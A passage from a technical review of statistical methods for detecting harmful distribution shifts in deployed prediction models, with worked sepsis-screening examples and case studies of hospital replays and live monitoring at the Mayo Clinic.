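where the stake λₜ is between 0 and 1 and also depends only on earlier pairs. If there is no shift, the two scores have the same distribution and the expected gain is zero, however bad the classifier is. With a stake of 0.5 and scores of 0.7 for the target record and 0.4 for the source record, wealth grows by 15%. Every pair is first used for testing and then for training, so the method avoids splitting the data. However, it needs a fresh source record for every target record, so a reference set of 1,000 patients is used up after 1,000 new ones.

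### Conformal test martingales

Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, bet on the rank of each new observation among those seen so far. Their null hypothesis is that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the same observations is equally likely. Independent observations from one distribution satisfy this. The procedure is as follows:

1. Give each observation a score, such as the model's error or the distance from the input to its nearest neighbour in the training data.
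2. Compute *p*, the share of all scores so far that are lower than the newest, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + ε(*p* − 0.5), where ε is 1 for a bet on high ranks, −1 for a bet on low ranks and 0 for no bet.

If the newest score is higher than 95% of the others, a bet on high ranks raises the wealth by 45%. The wealth starts out split equally among the three values of ε, and a little of it moves between them at each step.

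One experiment used models trained to predict the quality of white wines. The martingale ran on 1,000 more white wines and then on red ones, with an alarm set for when its wealth reached 100. A martingale based on a neural network's signed errors needed a median of 55 red wines to raise the alarm. One based on a support vector model's absolute errors needed a median of 720, and in at least a quarter of the runs it raised no alarm within 1,000 wines. The nearest-neighbour distance, which needs no labels, was fastest, with a median of 29. However, white and red wines differ greatly in their chemistry, and this score would react just as quickly to a shift that left the predictions as accurate as before.

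Over a long period without a shift, the bettor loses nearly everything. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues, the median wealth after a million observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. They therefore combine the martingale with CUSUM, which compares current wealth with its lowest earlier value, as if the bettor had started at that point. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure sums the ratios of current wealth to wealth at each earlier time. An alarm threshold of *c* then guarantees an average of at least *c* observations before a false alarm. In the fever example, a threshold of 1,000 gives a delay of about 66 patients, regardless of when the change occurs.

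The average run length does not reliably predict when a particular false alarm will come. In simulations by Vovk and colleagues with a threshold of one million, false alarms came after 1.125 million observations on average, but a quarter came before 320,000.

Podkopaev and Ramdas show two weaknesses of conformal martingales. If the data have already shifted when monitoring begins, the new observations are exchangeable with one another and the wealth does not grow. When 100 unshifted observations came first, many runs still missed a shift that lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Vovk and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting with about 1,000 source observations, but the wealth can still stop growing once the new data no longer look unusual. The wealth also does not measure harm. It behaved similarly during a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one, even though its scores used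 the true labels.

### Confidence sequences for the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the model's *risk*, its average loss, has risen by more than a tolerance. They compute an upper confidence bound for the source risk from a labelled sample. After each new outcome, they update a lower bound for the average target risk so far, and they raise an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the source bound plus the tolerance. The lower bounds form a *confidence sequence*, which is valid at all times simultaneously, so the hospital can check it after every patient instead of only at one sample size chosen in advance, as an ordinary confidence bound would require.

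Suppose the screening model's error rate on source data is 18%, the margin for uncertainty is 2.5 points and the tolerance is 5 points. An alarm then requires the lower bound on the target error rate to exceed 25.5%. If the true error rate has risen to 31%, even an ordinary bound would need about 270 labelled patients to exceed that threshold half the time, and a confidence sequence needs more. The concept shift that raised the error rate to 22% should not cause an alarm, because the increase is within the tolerance.

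The method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm without assuming a particular type of shift, even if the target distribution keeps changing. It requires independent observations and a bounded loss. When Podkopaev and Ramdas altered images of handwritten digits, their test consistently flagged changes in the digits' position, which made the network less accurate, but not other changes that were just as visible.

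A running average over all patients reacts slowly to late changes. If the error rate jumps from 18% to 31% after 1,000 patients, the running average takes another 625 patients to pass 23%, even if the hospital knows that average exactly. One remedy is to start a new test at every time point. This controls the average run length, meaning the expected time until a false alarm, rather than the probability of ever raising one. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

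All these tests need the model's actual errors, although the labels used to compute them may arrive late. Later methods replace the errors with estimates or combine a few true labels with many predicted ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach.

### WATCH

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, change the null hypothesis of the conformal martingale so that it allows for covariate shift. Their method is meant for models that give a *prediction set*, a range of outcomes that should contain the true one in, say, 90% of cases. It runs two martingales side by side:

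1. The input martingale uses nearest-neighbour distances and needs no labels.
2. The main martingale uses the model's errors and needs labels. At first it works like an ordinary conformal martingale.
3. When the input martingale passes a threshold, a domain classifier begins to estimate density ratios. The main martingale then ranks each new error among source errors weighted by these ratios, and the prediction sets use the same weights.
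4. If the main martingale still reaches its alarm threshold, either the probability of the outcome given the input has changed or the weights are wrong. WATCH diagnoses an extreme covariate shift if the input martingale has also detected a change, and a concept shift if it has not.

In one experiment, a neural network made predictions from a US survey of medical spending, and a harmless covariate shift began after 500 of 3,000 cases. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm. On average over 200 runs, the weighted martingale stayed below its threshold, and the prediction intervals narrowed while still containing the true value at least 90% of the time. On small colour photographs, the ordinary martingale flagged even a slight change in brightness that affected less than half of the images. The weighted martingale raised an alarm only at the strongest level, with 70% of the images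 affected.

Prinster and colleagues compared their methods' delays in detecting concept shifts with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods. In the first two columns, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%, and in the last two, the average run length is set to 20,000 observations.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Confidence sequence | Weighted martingale, Shiryaev–Roberts | Restarted confidence sequences |
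|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The weighted martingale was three to five times as fast under the stricter limit. With the average run length fixed, its advantage was small on medical spending and absent on bicycle rentals. A martingale alarm also means only that the errors no longer follow the expected distribution, whereas a confidence sequence alarm means that the prediction sets miss the true value more often than before.

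A model can lose accuracy under a covariate shift even when the test adapts to that shift. When the share of fevers doubled in the screening example, the error rate rose from 18% to 31%. Weighting the source errors by the correct density ratios also gives 31%, so the main martingale is not expected to grow. The prediction sets remain valid because more of them include both outcomes, but a hospital that uses only the model's alerts would get no warning of the 13-point drop in accuracy.

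WATCH can also misdiagnose a shift. If a virus causes more fevers and also changes what a fever indicates, both martingales may rise, and WATCH would classify this as an extreme covariate shift. The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated density ratios are correct. Earlier versions of the paper omitted a condition from the theorem behind this guarantee, that each observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected this, and the covariate-shift hypothesis that WATCH tests satisfies the condition. Without labels, only the input martingale can run, and it is an ordinary test for covariate shift.

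### Dependence between neighbouring observations

Permutation tests and conformal martingales both assume that every ordering of the data is equally likely if there is no shift. This is false when neighbouring observations resemble each other, as they do during a flu wave or while one technician is on duty. Shuffling breaks up such runs, so the shuffled batches differ less from each other than the real ones do.

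Suppose the correlation between daily average scores is 0.5 for days one apart, 0.25 for days two apart, and so on. The variance of the mean over a long window is then three times what it would be if the days were independent. A permutation test that shuffles the days at level 0.05 will give false alarms about 26% of the time, and longer windows do not lower that rate. A conformal martingale can also grow during a long run of similar cases. Its alarm would correctly indicate that the data are not exchangeable, but the long-run distribution may not have changed.

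Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new observations in randomly shuffled batches. Shuffling each day's patients removes patterns within the day, but not a flu wave that lasts for weeks. For a permutation test, the analyst can shuffle whole weeks instead of days, which preserves the dependence within each week. But this leaves few possible assignments, since eight weeks can be split into four reference weeks and four monitoring weeks in only 70 ways. For CUSUM, the hospital can set the threshold using long stretches of its own past data, if it has enough data from periods when the model worked.

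### Choosing the window length

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detection depends heavily on sample size, which favours long windows, but a long window also delays the result. The following table gives the average delay for a hospital with 100 independent patients a day and a known normal fever rate of 20%. Every monitor has one false alarm a year on average, and the shift begins at the start of a window.

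| Monitor | Fevers rise to 24.4% | Fevers rise to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test | 26 days | 1 day |
| Weekly test | 10 days | 7 days |
| Four-weekly test | 28 days | 28 days |
| CUSUM on daily shares | 8 days | 2 days |

The best window depends on the size of the shift. Daily tests have little power against the small rise, while the four-weekly test almost certainly detects it, but only after four weeks. CUSUM does well in both cases because it has no fixed window. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* likewise describes CUSUM as better suited than window-based methods to small, gradual changes.

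The age of the reference window also matters. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) compared 11 years of loan data with a fixed reference. Natural drift eventually pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum, so it could not rise in response to further shifts. A moving reference avoids this but can miss gradual change. If the fever rate rises by half a percentage point a week and the hospital compares each week's 700 patients with the previous week's, a test at level 0.05 raises an alarm only about 6% of the time, even though the rate doubles within 40 weeks.

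## Can harmful shifts be told from benign ones in practice?

After a monitor of unlabelled data raises an alarm, the hospital still has to find out whether its model has got worse. Researchers have tried to find this out by predicting where the model errs, identifying the type of shift, reproducing the shift on labelled source data, and collecting a few new labels. Each approach depends on a different assumption.

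### Predicting the model's errors

A model may be reliable overall but often wrong about certain kinds of cases. If those cases become more common, its performance will probably fall. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use this idea to replace the true errors that the confidence sequences of Podkopaev and Ramdas require:

1. Train an *error estimator* on labelled source data to predict how large the model's error will be for a given input.
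2. On other labelled source data, try out pairs of thresholds. A true error above the threshold *q* counts as high, and the estimator *selects* a case if its predicted error is above a second threshold.
3. Discard the pairs for which too many selected cases turn out not to have a high error (more than 20% in the experiments). Of the rest, keep the pair that finds the most high-error cases.
4. After deployment, track the share of cases that the estimator selects.

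The estimator only has to rank cases roughly. In experiments on four tabular datasets, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variance in the errors, but the calibrated thresholds still flagged 40% to 90% of the high-error cases.

The false-alarm guarantee comes from a short calculation. Let *E* be the error on a case, and let *S* = 1 if the estimator selects it. If *Q* averages over all deployed cases so far, then

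*Q*(*E* > *q*) ≥ *Q*(*S* = 1, *E* > *q*) = *Q*(*S* = 1) − *Q*(*S* = 1, *E* ≤ *q*) ≥ *Q*(*S* = 1) − *P*(*S* = 1, *E* ≤ *q*)

The first step leaves out the high-error cases that the estimator misses. The last step requires that wrong selections be no larger a share of all cases than they were in the source data. The hospital can estimate the final expression because the selected share needs no labels and the other term comes from the source data. It raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound for this expression exceeds an upper bound for the source share of high errors plus a tolerance. If the assumption about wrong selections holds at all times, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds.

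The assumption can fail for the sepsis screening model. Suppose the estimator selects every patient with a fever. On source data, it selects 20% of all patients, made up of 14% whom the model classifies wrongly and 6% whom it classifies correctly. A hospital using this estimator would therefore have to accept that 30% of its selections are wrong. The model's total error rate is 18%. Now suppose an infection that always causes a fever adds 100 septic patients per 1,000, replacing healthy patients without a fever. The model classifies all the new patients correctly, so its error rate is still 18%. But the estimator now selects 30% of patients, and the calculated error rate is at least 24%. With enough data, the monitor will raise an alarm about this harmless shift.

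The estimator can also miss a harmful shift. In the concept shift that raised the error rate to 22%, the number of fevers did not change, so the selected share stayed at 20% and triggered no alarm. The guarantee does not cover such misses. Solozobov changed only the outcomes in loan data, and four label-free measures of scores, features, entropy and confidence did not change at all in any window. An error estimator that uses only the inputs would not have changed either.

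Amoukou and colleagues report that their assumption held for about half of the shifts they tested, and that when it failed, the excess of wrong selections was often below one percentage point. They checked the assumption only at the end of each run, although the guarantee requires it to hold throughout. A hospital could allow for a known excess, but would need target labels to measure that excess.

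Their main experiments use a more sensitive version of the test, which compares the same lower bound with the source share of cases that are both selected and high-error. The correction for wrong selections then cancels out, so the test only checks whether the estimator selects more cases than before. In the screening example, any rise in fevers would eventually trigger it.

To create shifts, the researchers removed most training cases of one kind, such as those with high values of one feature, and gradually brought such cases back after deployment. The sensitive version detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors directly detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. These figures are not directly comparable because the two methods defined harm differently. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful by the first definition and 1,218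 by the second. The threshold for a "high" error was also based on whether the estimator could recognise such errors, not on whether they mattered in practice.

In a test on US census data, models trained on one state's 2014 data predicted incomes in other states over five years. The sensitive version detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The original version had even fewer false alarms but much less power. These results are the most convincing because the shifts were natural. In a separate comparison, Detectron detected more harmful shifts but had far more false alarms. It raised an alarm on 66% of the 100-case batches that had no shift, so its calibration had probably failed.

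### Identifying the type of shift

If the hospital knew the type of shift, it could choose a suitable way to estimate the damage. Roschewitz and colleagues try to identify the type from medical images by combining the softmax test with MMD on embeddings from a self-supervised network. When either test detects a shift, they estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, resample the reference images to match it, and repeat both tests.

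If the embeddings no longer differ after the resampling, the shift counts as a prevalence shift. If they still differ, there must be a covariate shift. In that case, the shift counts as mixed if the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, and as a pure covariate shift otherwise.

With 500 images, this procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of shifts between scanners or sites. With 1,000 images, it identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts, though only about 75% of mixed shifts for some collections. All the shifts came from resampling existing collections, so each belonged to one of the three types by design.

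A finding of prevalence shift means only that the second comparison found no significant difference. With few images, that comparison could also fail to detect a subtle scanner change.

A stronger counterexample is the scanner described earlier, which changed the model's scores just as an outbreak would. The true prevalence is still 10%, but the procedure estimates 30% and resamples the reference images to match that estimate. The outputs now match, but the embeddings still differ because of the scanner, so the procedure reports a mixed shift even though the prevalence has not changed.

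Even when the procedure correctly identifies the type of shift, it does not show whether the shift is harmful. For a prevalence shift, the hospital can calculate the new accuracy from the known sensitivity and false-positive rate. A covariate shift may come from a new scanner or from different patients. The procedure cannot tell which, and either may be harmless. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding metadata, such as scanner type and patient age, to narrow down the cause.

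### Reproducing the shift on labelled data

Importance weighting, which gave exactly the right accuracy when the share of fevers doubled, weights each labelled source case by its density ratio *w*. Even under a pure covariate shift, it needs enough source cases of every kind found in the target.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 labelled source patients are over 85, but half of the target patients are. Each of the ten gets a weight of 50, and the others get about 0.5. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², gives about 40, so the 1,000 labelled patients provide about as much information as 40 would without weights. Analysts often cap the weights to make the estimate more stable. With a cap of 5, however, patients over 85 make up about 9% of the weighted sample instead of 50%. If the source has no patients over 85, the software will still return an estimate, but it will describe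 only the younger patients.

Weighting also fails after a data fault, such as the failed database join described earlier. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce data faults and population changes separately:

1. Use pipeline records to find out what has gone wrong, for example that age is missing in 60% of current records.
2. Create the same fault in the labelled reference data. Here that means deleting ages at random at the same rate and filling the gaps as the live system does.
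3. Compare reference and current data using only features that the fault does not affect, and weight the reference cases accordingly.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known labels.

They also describe how to reproduce failed joins, outdated summaries, delayed events, and changed codes or formulas. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the estimated accuracy when the fault was missing data and the population had also changed.

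| Data | Assume accuracy is unchanged | Ordinary weighting | Reproduce only the fault | Reproduce both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark tasks | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Music-streaming cancellations | 13.5 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes gave the best estimate in every row, but for loan defaults ordinary weighting was nearly as good. For the F1 score on the same loans, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate than either method. The researchers simulated the faults and gave the method complete information about them. When four faults occurred together, the estimates became less accurate as the method was given information about fewer of them.

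The same approach can estimate how much a repair would help by running the test with and without the fault. In a simulated twelve-week example with the streaming service, a failed join affected many customers in week 6, but repairing it would hardly have helped. Correcting a changed payment code would have improved F1 the most. Ranking faults by the number of affected records would have led engineers to repair the wrong one first.

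In week 8 of the same example, the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show it, and the true labels arrived only after 37 days. The fall occurred even without the simulated faults, and the share of customers who cancelled had nearly doubled since the week before. Leest and colleagues do not know the cause. Customers with the same recorded features may have become more likely to cancel, a change that no weighting of old cases can reproduce.

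### Checking a few new labels

Rabanser and colleagues suggested an early shortcut in which an expert labels the cases that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target, and the analyst checks whether the model is right about them. This quickly shows how the model handles a new kind of case, but it can greatly exaggerate the harm. For example, when the fever rate rises from 20% to 22%, the most target-like patients are those with a fever. The model is wrong about 70% of them, as it was before the shift, but its overall accuracy has fallen by only 1.3 points.

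Labeling a random sample of target cases avoids this problem. If the error rate on source data is known to be 18%, 100 labels are enough to detect a rise to 31% about 92% of the time at level 0.05. Detecting a rise to 22% with 80% power requires about 600 labels, which would take a month at the 20 labels a day reported by one engineer quoted earlier.

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of labels by adding *synthetic labels*, which are another model's guesses at the true outcomes. Their estimate of the deployed model's error rate is

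η × (synthetic error rate on unlabelled cases) + (true error rate on labelled cases) − η × (synthetic error rate on labelled cases)

where η controls how much the synthetic labels count. Suppose a hospital has 1,500 unlabelled and 100 labelled patients and sets η to 1. According to the synthetic labels, the screening model is wrong about 20% of the unlabelled patients and 18% of the labelled ones. The true labels show that it is wrong about 26% of the labelled patients, so the synthetic labels understated the error by 8 points. The corrected estimate is 20% + 26% − 18% = 28%.

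If the labelled patients are a random sample of the current ones, the two synthetic error rates have the same expected value, so they cancel out on average. The estimate is then unbiased even if the synthetic labels are very inaccurate, provided the analyst chooses η using only earlier data. Zhang and colleagues combine the estimate with a confidence sequence, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the type of shift.

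A monitor without target labels can't have this guarantee and still detect every harmful shift, because it can't distinguish two cases with the same inputs but different outcomes. The few true labels eventually reveal a concept shift even if the synthetic labels do not, because the true labels differ between the two cases.

Good synthetic labels make the estimate more precise. With 15 unlabelled cases for each labelled one and the best η, the formulas imply that a correlation of 0.5 between true and synthetic errors improves precision as much as having about 30% more labels, and a correlation of 0.8 improves it as much as having 2.5 times as many. The confidence sequence loses part of this gain because it has to allow for corrected estimates below 0% or above 100%.

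In the experiments, each time step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled cases, so the time step of an alarm equals the number of true labels used by then.

| Task | Average error exceeds the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with synthetic labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy photographs | 600 | about 800 | about 760 |
| Answering increasingly hard questions | 280 | about 530 | about 500 |

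The synthetic labels therefore saved only 30 to 40 true labels. In the question-answering task, the quality of the labelling model made a larger difference. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the alarm came after an average of 450 labels, compared with 509 for the weakest labeller. When η was fixed at 1, the weakest labeller gave almost no advantage over true labels alone. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a hospital with a stricter limit would need more labels. A monitor that used no target labels raised no alarm during the photograph experiment.

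The guarantee fails if the labelled cases are not a random sample. A lender's correction, for example, would measure the synthetic labels' bias only for accepted applicants. Choosing cases to label because they resemble the target data causes the same problem, unless the analyst knows each case's chance of selection and corrects for it. Missing labels also weaken the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues describe a version for labels that arrive only at some time steps, but it fills the gaps with an unlabelled method, so it again needs an assumption about wrong selections.

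### What must be true for an alarm to mean harm

| Strategy | An alarm means harm if | Can the hospital check this? |
|---|---|---|
| Error estimator (original version) | wrong selections are no larger a share of all cases than on source data | Not without target labels |
| Type of shift | the verdict is correct and this type of shift harms this model | Partly: unlabelled data can refute a pure prevalence shift but not confirm one |
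| Reproduced shift | the source covers the new cases, the analyst knows of every important data fault, and outcomes for the same features have not changed | Coverage yes, faults partly, outcomes not without target labels |
| New labels | the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases and the labels are correct | Largely, because the hospital draws the sample itself |

The three label-free strategies make assumptions about how patients, records and outcomes have changed, which is what the hospital is trying to find out. Random labelling depends instead on the hospital's own labelling procedure. The label-free estimates are most useful while labels are still being collected. For example, if a reproduced data fault appears to lower accuracy by ten points, the hospital can repair it without waiting for hundreds of outcomes. If the estimates show no loss, the hospital should still label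 a random sample, because none of the three strategies can rule out a concept shift.

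## How do these detectors behave in real deployments?

Most evidence on shift detectors in hospitals comes from replays, in which researchers run a monitor through old records in date order and compare its alarms with known outcomes. The shifts are real, but the researchers know when they happened, and nobody has to investigate the alarms. Reports from live monitors are rarer. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as often manual and ad hoc, relying on informal feedback, retrospective audits and adverse event reports. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* adds that such monitoring depends on labels that radiologists assign by hand.

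### COVID-19 in two replays

Kore and colleagues, in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replayed 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system near Toronto. The classifier they monitored predicts 14 findings, such as pneumonia. Their monitor combined features from an autoencoder with the classifier's predicted probabilities. An MMD test at level 0.05 compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, with a 30-day gap between the periods.

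The test raised an alarm when COVID-19 arrived and again when the first wave ended, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed stable throughout.

Some delay is inevitable because a 30-day window takes 30 days to fill with new cases. In the spring of 2020, when the patients were changing fastest, the hospitals also took fewer X-rays. The researchers lengthened the windows until each held 500 images, which made the monitor even slower to detect changes.

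The second alarm also follows from the design. Both windows move forward, so 60 days after a lasting change the reference window begins to fill with changed cases, and after 90 days it contains nothing else. The alarm then stops, even if the hospital has not returned to normal. When the hospital returns to normal, recent images differ from the reference again, which triggers the second alarm. An alarm from this monitor therefore means that patients differ from those of two months earlier, not necessarily from those on whom the hospital validated the model.

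The shift may have reduced the model's performance even though the AUROC stayed stable. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, and averaging over them can hide a loss in one. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, while the F1 scores for single findings were more sensitive. A program also extracted the labels from radiology reports, and its accuracy could change if radiologists wrote their reports differently.

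Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, replayed the same period with a model that instead predicts, from laboratory results and other records, whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. The data covered 143,049 patients at seven Toronto-area hospitals. Two of the hospitals belong to Trillium, so the two replays are not fully independent. The monitor applied an MMD test to the model's outputs.

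The test found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but with a 14-day rolling window it found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's initial lockdown. This would happen if the rest of the data diluted the signal from a few unusual weeks.

### Changes in the mix of patients

Kore and colleagues also measured how much the case mix has to change before the combined test detects it. They replaced between 5% and 50% of a target batch of 4,000 images with images from a single group of patients. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

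| Group added | Share of source patients | Replacement needed for detection | Share of target patients at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 35 | 6% | 5% | 11% |
| Inpatients | 57% | 30% | 70% |
| Aged 65 and over | 62% | 30% | 73% |

Part of the difference comes from dilution, as with the retinal images. Replacing 30% of the batch raised the share of older patients by only 11 percentage points. But the test needed a rise of only 5 points to detect a shift toward young patients, so their X-rays must also be more distinctive. Rarity alone cannot explain the pattern, because the test was better at detecting an increase in inpatients than in outpatients, even though outpatients make up only 19% of the source. Kore and colleagues see a possible inequity, since a hospital would get an earlier warning about a change affecting young patients than about one affecting older patients.

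The test was worst at detecting a change in the sex ratio. With 500 images in each batch, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when the researchers replaced half of the target images with images of men. With 4,000 images, the test detected the change only once they had replaced 40%. If half of the source patients are men, replacing 40% makes the target batch 70% male.

A hospital can detect this change much more easily from its records of each patient's sex. With 4,000 patients in each batch, simply comparing the recorded shares would detect a rise from 50% to 52.5% about 61% of the time. Image tests are more useful for features a hospital doesn't record, such as race or ethnicity at Trillium.

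Sample size also determines how soon a detector can raise an alarm. After exclusions, the Trillium data contain about 4,000 X-rays a month, so even this large hospital system would need a month to fill one batch. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would need ten months.

In the seven-hospital replay, Subasri and colleagues likewise found no significant shift between the sexes. They found shifts for age groups under 65, which were larger in younger groups, and for patients admitted from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals. The test raised an alarm when a model trained at community hospitals was applied at academic hospitals, but not the reverse. MMD is symmetric, but the results can differ by direction because the test compares the outputs of a model trained on the source hospitals, and each direction uses a different model.

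The monitor detected some changes in laboratory testing but not others. Two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, and the monitor detected no shift. At another hospital, doctors began ordering fewer tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and at a different time fewer for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. The paper is inconsistent about which drop came first, but the monitor detected both. For patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12. A change in how often doctors order a test can therefore affect a model more than a change in the test itself.

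Subasri and colleagues call the shifts they detected harmful and report that these shifts reduced AUROC, AUPRC or both. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precise the model's alerts are across levels of sensitivity. But they did not set a minimum decline for a shift to count as harmful, and the two measures can disagree. When the model moved from community to academic hospitals, its AUROC for younger patients rose by 0.07 while its AUPRC fell by 0.26. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is, so it can fall simply because fewer patients die.

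### From an alarm to an update

Subasri and colleagues used the alarms to decide when to retrain their model. They tested daily from March 2019 to August 2020 and tried several settings. The best results came from a significance level of 0.01, tests on 1,000 hospital stays, and retraining on the previous 60 days of data.

They chose these settings based on the retrained model's performance, not the share of alarms that were justified. A level of 0.01 may not suit a hospital where retraining costs more or investigations take longer. Daily testing over 18 months also means about 550 tests, so even if nothing changed, a valid test would produce false alarms on five or six days at level 0.01 and about 27 days at level 0.05. These days would cluster because consecutive 14-day windows share 13 days. The study applies none of the corrections for repeated testing described earlier.

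Retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. But the reported gain during the pandemic, 0.44 in AUROC over a model that was never updated, is hard to believe. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the old model would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance. Elsewhere in the study, the model's AUROC for different diagnoses ranges from 0.75 to 0.87. The gain may be 0.44 percentage points, which would be too small to matter to most hospitals.

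### Live monitoring at the Mayo Clinic

One of the few published counts of alarms from a live system comes from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes the monitoring of a model that looks for remaining cancer cells in patients treated for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer. The model classifies every cell in a sample, and a technologist then reviews and corrects the result.

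The monitor takes 10,000 cells from each sample, compresses their measurements into principal components and reconstructs them. A sample triggers an alert if its reconstruction error is more than three standard deviations from the reference average. The laboratory declares drift only if at least five samples on the same day deviate in the same direction.

Between May and November 2024, 26 of 874 samples triggered an alert, about one a week. If the errors followed a normal distribution, chance alone would have produced two or three. The laboratory investigated all 26 and found a cause for each:

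| Cause | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Leukaemia with more than 40% abnormal cells | 17 |
| Other blood cancers or disorders without the usual marker CD5 | 4 |
| Mantle cell lymphoma, a different cancer | 3 |
| Leukaemia with unusual markers | 2 |

The 26 flagged samples were unusual, so none of the alerts was a false alarm, but the model did not necessarily misclassify them. The 17 samples with many cancer cells stood out because most patients in the training data had few, and a large population of cancer cells should be easier to find than a small one. Mantle cell lymphoma is a more serious problem. In one such sample during validation, the model classified about 400,000 of 419,000 abnormal cells as normal.

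The technologists found 13 positive samples that the model had missed. Seheult and colleagues do not report how many of these triggered an alert, but comparing the missed samples with the causes of the alerts gives an upper limit. Five of the missed samples lacked CD5, and only four alerts were for such samples. Seven others had CD5 but did not look like typical leukaemia, and at most five alerts were for samples of that kind. The last was a typical leukaemia with very few cancer cells. At least four of the 13 missed samples therefore triggered no alert, and at most nine of the 26 alerts (35%) were for missed cancers.

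The laboratory's results never met its criterion for drift, but this is weak evidence that nothing changed. The laboratory analysed about seven samples per working day, and nearly all of them would have had to trigger an alert to meet the criterion. Suppose a faulty reagent raised the share of samples that trigger an alert from 3% to 20%. At least five of seven samples would then do so on only about one day in 200. The weekly number of alerts would rise from one to seven, and a CUSUM chart could detect that increase much sooner.

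The model's accuracy and other figures from the validation study imply that it correctly classified about 85% of negative samples without human help, but in the six months of live use it correctly classified only 59%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the technologists in live use started from the model's output instead of analysing each sample from scratch. They also corrected the false positives, which protected patients. Still, a hospital that relied on the drift criterion alone would have had no reason to look for this difference.

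The laboratory also had experts re-examine 14 randomly chosen samples each month that the technologists had reported as negative. After six months, the experts had found one missed cancer in 84 samples. This gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the negative reports were correct, which the number of drift alerts could not show.

### Failures that no two-sample test is needed to find

Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe live monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Their tools include KS and chi-squared tests on scanner settings and patient characteristics. They do not report how many drift alarms these tests raised or how many of those alarms they confirmed. Simpler signals revealed most of the problems they describe.

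For two algorithms, the weekly number of runs fell to zero. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent these scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the technical infrastructure had stopped images from reaching the algorithm. A two-sample test could not have detected either failure, because there were no new images to compare.

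Another chart showed far more interactions with an algorithm's results than usual. The cause was a new user who had been opening the wrong algorithm's results by mistake. The alarm correctly flagged unusual activity, but the model was working normally. The team improved its training materials in response.

A third problem did come from a shift in the inputs. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck began to fail on images from a new type of CT scanner. The failure rate rose during much of 2024, but individual staff reports did not reveal a pattern. The team found the cause only in its annual review, when it compared successful and failed scans. The failures came from the large images and thin slices that the scanner often produced, not from the scanner itself.

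The team then stopped sending such images to the algorithm. This saved time, because the algorithm often ran for more than an hour before failing, while specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries by hand. Cook and colleagues also use alerts for any new scanner model or any setting outside the range seen before. Such an alert needs only one case, so it can come much earlier than one based on a whole batch, but it doesn't show whether the algorithm can handle the new images.

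Both live reports come from the same organisation, and in both, people review the algorithms' results. The reports therefore show what alarms look like in a well-staffed system, but not what happens when a hospital has no one to investigate them. Solozobov's loan study was another replay. Confirming an alarm in credit is slow because a consumer loan's outcome takes 12 to 36 months to become known, according to Solozobov.

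### What share of alarms signals harm?

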